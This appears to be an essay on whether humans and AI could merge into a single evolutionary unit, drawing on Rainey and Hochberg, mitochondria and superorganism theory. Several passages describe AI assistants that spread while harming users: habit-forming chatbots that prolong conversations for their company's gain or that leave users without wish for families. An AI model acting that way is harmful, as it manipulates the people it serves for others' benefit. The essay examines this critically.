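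Something also has to limit conflict between the parts. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, argues that none of the major transitions could have proceeded stably otherwise. If children inherited mitochondria from both parents, the two kinds would compete inside the child, and a kind that multiplied faster could spread even if it made the child ill. Inheritance from one parent mostly prevents this. But in some plants, mitochondrial genes still stop the plant from making pollen, which doesn't harm the mitochondria because they reach the next generation through seeds.

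Finally, the parts lose the ability to reproduce alone. Human mitochondria have only 37 genes, whereas free-living bacteria usually have thousands, and genes in the cell's nucleus now code for most of the proteins that mitochondria need. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* treats this loss as part of what distinguishes a new individual from a group that only cooperates. Butler's clover and bumblebee need each other, but each still produces its own offspring.

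### Tying partners together from outside

In his 2023 paper, Rainey argued that partners can acquire these features from their surroundings before they evolve any of their own. He calls this ecological scaffolding, and he illustrates it with an experiment by Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell on two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green:

1. The researchers put equal numbers of both strains into 60 small wells, where an even mixture looked yellow.
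2. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 wells closest to yellow and discarded the rest.
3. They took two samples of about 100 cells from each well they had kept, and used each sample to start a new well.
4. They repeated this for 35 rounds, alongside a comparison in which they chose the 30 wells at random.

Green cells grow faster, and they took over every well in the comparison. The mixture survived where the researchers selected for yellow. The bacteria had not evolved any way to cooperate, but the transfer scheme made each mixture reproduce as a unit, so selection could act on the mixture.

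Rainey expects such a scheme to favour strains that hold the mixture together themselves. Suppose each well has two offspring, and a mutation raises the share that resemble their parent from one in ten to one in two. An ordinary well then leaves 0.2 good copies of itself on average and the mutant's well leaves 1, so the mutation should spread quickly. In mathematical models, such interactions kept offspring similar to their parents even after the imposed scheme ended.

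A law or custom could do the same for people and AI. Rainey's scenario needs two rules:

- Everyone must have an AI device, which learns from its owner.
- When someone has a child, the contents of the parent's device go onto the child's device.

A child would then inherit both genes and an AI that had adapted to a parent. If some pairings of person and AI led to more surviving children than others, the pairings would meet Lewontin's three conditions. The AI would not have to copy itself or become part of anyone's DNA. Rainey points out that parents already hand down phones with apps and information still on them.

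At first only the device would be fully dependent, since people could manage without it. Rainey expects selection on the pairs to make people dependent too. He considers the objection that families can also hand down hammers, which affect survival and have changed along with their users. He answers that AI learns from people and responds in real time, so the two could adapt to each other much faster. That is a good reason to expect faster change, but it means the basic argument applies to any inherited tool.

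Rainey leans towards copying AI from one parent only, as with mitochondria, to avoid conflict. He also worries that a government or religious group might alter what parents pass on to steer people's behaviour. Such interference would also undermine the merger. If a government rewrote every device each year, children's AI would reflect the latest policy rather than their parents' AI, and the human-AI pairs would no longer inherit much.

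### A part that people made themselves

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and Hochberg apply the history of the complex cell to AI. They imagine an AI that is spread across society and doesn't reproduce, but works as a unit. It would coordinate people's memory and decisions, while people supplied energy, bodies and offspring. In a blog post with the same title, Bownds (2025) reads the paper as suggesting that competition between cultures could become competition between combinations of a culture and its AI.

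*Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) lists two early signs that humans and AI are becoming one evolving unit: AI's influence on whom people marry and which jobs they get, and people's growing reliance on it for memory and decisions. Rainey and Hochberg acknowledge that their comparison with two merging microbes has a weakness, because both microbes were reproducing independently before they merged, whereas people build AI. In that respect, AI is more like agriculture or language.

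In 2026, Rainey took up this difference by asking whether a new individual could form when a lineage makes a new component and then starts to inherit it, which he calls an autogenic transition. Transmissible cancers remain separate from the bodies they came from, but an escaped lineage can also become part of the larger unit again. In experiments with microbes, mutant cells that exploited simple groups of other cells came to found new groups, a role similar to that of eggs and sperm.

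He describes three ways in which people and AI might become linked:

| Route | What happens | Does the combination reproduce? |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent AI | Lasting systems influence which people have more children, but do not reproduce | No |
| Self-copying AI | AI lineages evolve by themselves and form partnerships with people | Yes, if the partners become reliably tied together |
| Inherited AI | Parents pass their AI on to their children | Yes, if the rule of transmission is stable |

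The AI that Rainey and Hochberg described in 2025 belongs in the first row. By Rainey's later standard, it could change human evolution without creating a new individual. He allows for a borderline case in which institutions let people have children only in conjunction with a particular AI. *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) sets out how to recognise a merger but doesn't predict one, according to the institute's announcement.

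Rainey also suggests that businesses could become such combinations. Companies compete with each other but don't ordinarily produce offspring. If a company's routines, knowledge and decisions were stored in an AI system, someone could copy that system to a new place and recruit new staff, and the new company would resemble the old one.

Franchises already do something similar with manuals and training, and a restaurant chain can open hundreds of nearly identical branches. But the head office decides where to open them, and a branch seldom opens branches of its own. AI could make the copies more accurate and cheaper, but this would still be controlled breeding as long as managers decided which businesses to copy.

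The staff would also differ from the mitochondria in a cell, because each new company would inherit its AI but hire its people from outside, much as many animals pick up gut microbes from their surroundings. Selection could then favour companies good at finding and replacing staff, whether or not those people's families did well. Rainey expects such businesses to choose and keep people according to how well they comply with the AI's routines.

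### Today's AI against the mitochondrion

| Feature | Cell and mitochondrion | Person and AI assistant today | Person and AI under Rainey's two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reproduction | Dividing cells share out their mitochondria | No: developers run more copies whether or not users have children | Yes: each child gets a copy of a parent's AI |
| Inheritance | Usually from one parent | Mostly from companies, employers and friends | From one parent or both |
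| Limits on conflict | Mostly effective | Weak: an assistant can spread while harming its users | Effective only if outsiders leave the AI alone |
| Lost independence | Neither partner normally lives alone | People can have children without AI | AI from the start, people perhaps later |

A person can pass an AI assistant to an unrelated colleague within minutes by recommending it. A companion chatbot could therefore gain millions of new users even if it left its users with no wish for a partner or children. By contrast, a mitochondrion that stopped its cell from reproducing would disappear with the cell.

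People also change assistants too often for a pairing to last. Even if 90% of users kept the same assistant each year, only about 7% would still have it after 25 years, roughly one human generation. Developers replace the models behind these assistants every few months, so even a user who never switches may have a very different AI by the time their child is old enough to use it.

This difference in speed would be a serious problem for Rainey's scenario even if his two rules were in force. Suppose an assistant has a habit-forming version and a restrained one, and every six months the habit-forming version's numbers grow 10% relative to the other's because its users stay longer. Over 25 years that compounds to a factor of 1.1^50, or about 117. To cancel that through selection on families, users of the restrained version would have to raise about 117 times as many children as users of the other.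 Rogers and McConnell could preserve their yellow mixtures because they selected among them every two days. Selection among families can't be nearly that strong or frequent.

Selection on human-AI pairs would be slow. If families using an AI had 10% more surviving children, the AI would take about 1,200 years to spread from 1% of families to half. Rainey would presumably answer that the AI does much of the adapting by learning. That could make people and AI fit each other quickly, but the AI would learn to meet whatever goals its developers set, which may have little to do with how many descendants a family has.

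Farming is a useful precedent. Farm families handed seed down to their children for thousands of years and came to depend on it, but this was not enough to make people and crops one evolving unit. Families also traded seed with neighbours, and crops and people still reproduce separately.

Companies avoid part of the difficulty because they can open a new branch in months, about as quickly as developers update AI. If a person and an AI ever start to evolve as a unit, this seems more likely to happen in a business than in a family.

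### New ways to store information, and superorganisms

Gillings and colleagues wrote in 2016 that people were already going through a major transition merging technology, biology and society. The claim is plausible if "major transition" is used in the looser sense of a change in how life stores and transmits information, since computers have greatly changed both. But writing also changed both, without requiring people to become part of a new organism.

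Gillings and colleagues thought people and technology might form a superorganism, a group so well integrated that it works like a single body. They argued that laws, traditions and institutions already hold human society together in this way, and that putting them into computer code binds society more tightly.

Insect colonies are the usual model for a superorganism. A honeybee colony produces new colonies that resemble it, because they descend from one queen. In his 2023 paper, Rainey points out that human societies don't leave offspring in this way. One society may expand and replace another, but he compares this to grey squirrels replacing red ones in parts of Britain, where one population took over the other's territory. He thinks people could become like bees only if a single line did all the reproducing, and calls that possibility infinitely remote.

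Others see more of a superorganism in human history. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes a proposal that closed groups of people with their own culture became simple higher-level organisms more than half a million years ago. In *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality*, Townsend, Ferraro and colleagues (2023) find that human cooperation shares division of labour, communication and linked fitness with many-celled bodies. But they divide a transition into two parts, the formation of a cooperative group and its transformation into an evolutionary entity. The shared features are better evidence of cooperation than of that transformation.

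Some biologists count only the conflict-free part of a group's behaviour as belonging to the superorganism. *The geometry of evolutionary conflict* gives the example of an insect colony, whose members agree about gathering food but may disagree about whether to feed male or female young. Similarly, a person and an AI assistant might both benefit when the assistant finds the quickest route home, but when it prolongs a conversation, the company behind it might gain while the user loses. The same analysis found that conflict over one trait can also worsen traits that are not in conflict. For instance, an assistant might become less useful for finding routes because its developers also designed it to hold attention.

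### What the parts stand to lose

Rainey stresses that the partners in the complex cell did not become equals. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which holds most of the genes and controls the cell, and the bacterium became a subordinate part. He sees no evolutionary reason why the partner that started a merger should end up in charge, so people could end up in the bacterium's role even though they invented AI.

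Hochberg is more relaxed about such a change, saying in the institute's 2025 press release that it wouldn't necessarily be threatening because past losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of life. That is true of the larger organisms that resulted, but it leaves out the interests of their parts. Cells between an embryo's fingers die so that the fingers can separate, and selection favours this because it helps the body. As far as anyone knows, cells don't value their own lives, but people do, and a stable combination of people and AI could harm some of them in ways that greater stability wouldn't justify.

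An AI that could spread only through its users' children would do badly if it ruined the users' health or kept them from having families. That would remove some of the opportunities for parasitism that today's chatbots and apps have. But this protection depends on users being unable to leave, and it covers only harms that reduce the number of descendants, so an AI could make people miserable and still have high fitness if they raised large families.

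People and AI can both gain without merging. Customers who can change assistants, and parents who can raise children without one, can keep a useful partnership and leave a bad one. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and Hochberg want people to steer the relationship so that they can still act for themselves. Protecting people's freedom to switch assistants or go without one would be a practical way to do that, and would also make a merger less likely.

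### Signs that a merger had begun

Heavy use of AI would be weak evidence, since people also depend on electricity without forming an organism with it. Researchers would need to follow families over generations and look for several things together:

- Children's AI would resemble their parents' AI more closely than that of unrelated people with similar incomes, languages and schools.
- Differences between families' AI would predict how many children and grandchildren they had, even after allowing for wealth and education.
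- A version of AI would die out when its users left few descendants, instead of finding new users elsewhere.
- People would find it increasingly difficult to have or raise children without AI, for example because hospitals and schools required it.

Researchers could check whether companies founded with a copied AI resemble the parent company more than its competitors do, and whether those new companies go on to found similar ones without a head office deciding each time. They could get answers much sooner for businesses than for families.

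Researchers would also have to keep questions about minds separate from questions about reproduction. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, distinguishes five levels of closeness between a person and an AI, from a tool that the user can drop without changing any habits to a system in which both maintain the same memories. Shi considers the highest level unproven. To demonstrate it, researchers would have to show, among other things, that a person's recollections change the AI's records and that those records change what the person later remembers.

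An AI diary might reach that level with its owner and be deleted when the owner dies. The two would have shared a mind in some sense but left no joint descendants. Conversely, a company that copied its AI into new branches could reproduce as a unit while its employees still thought for themselves.
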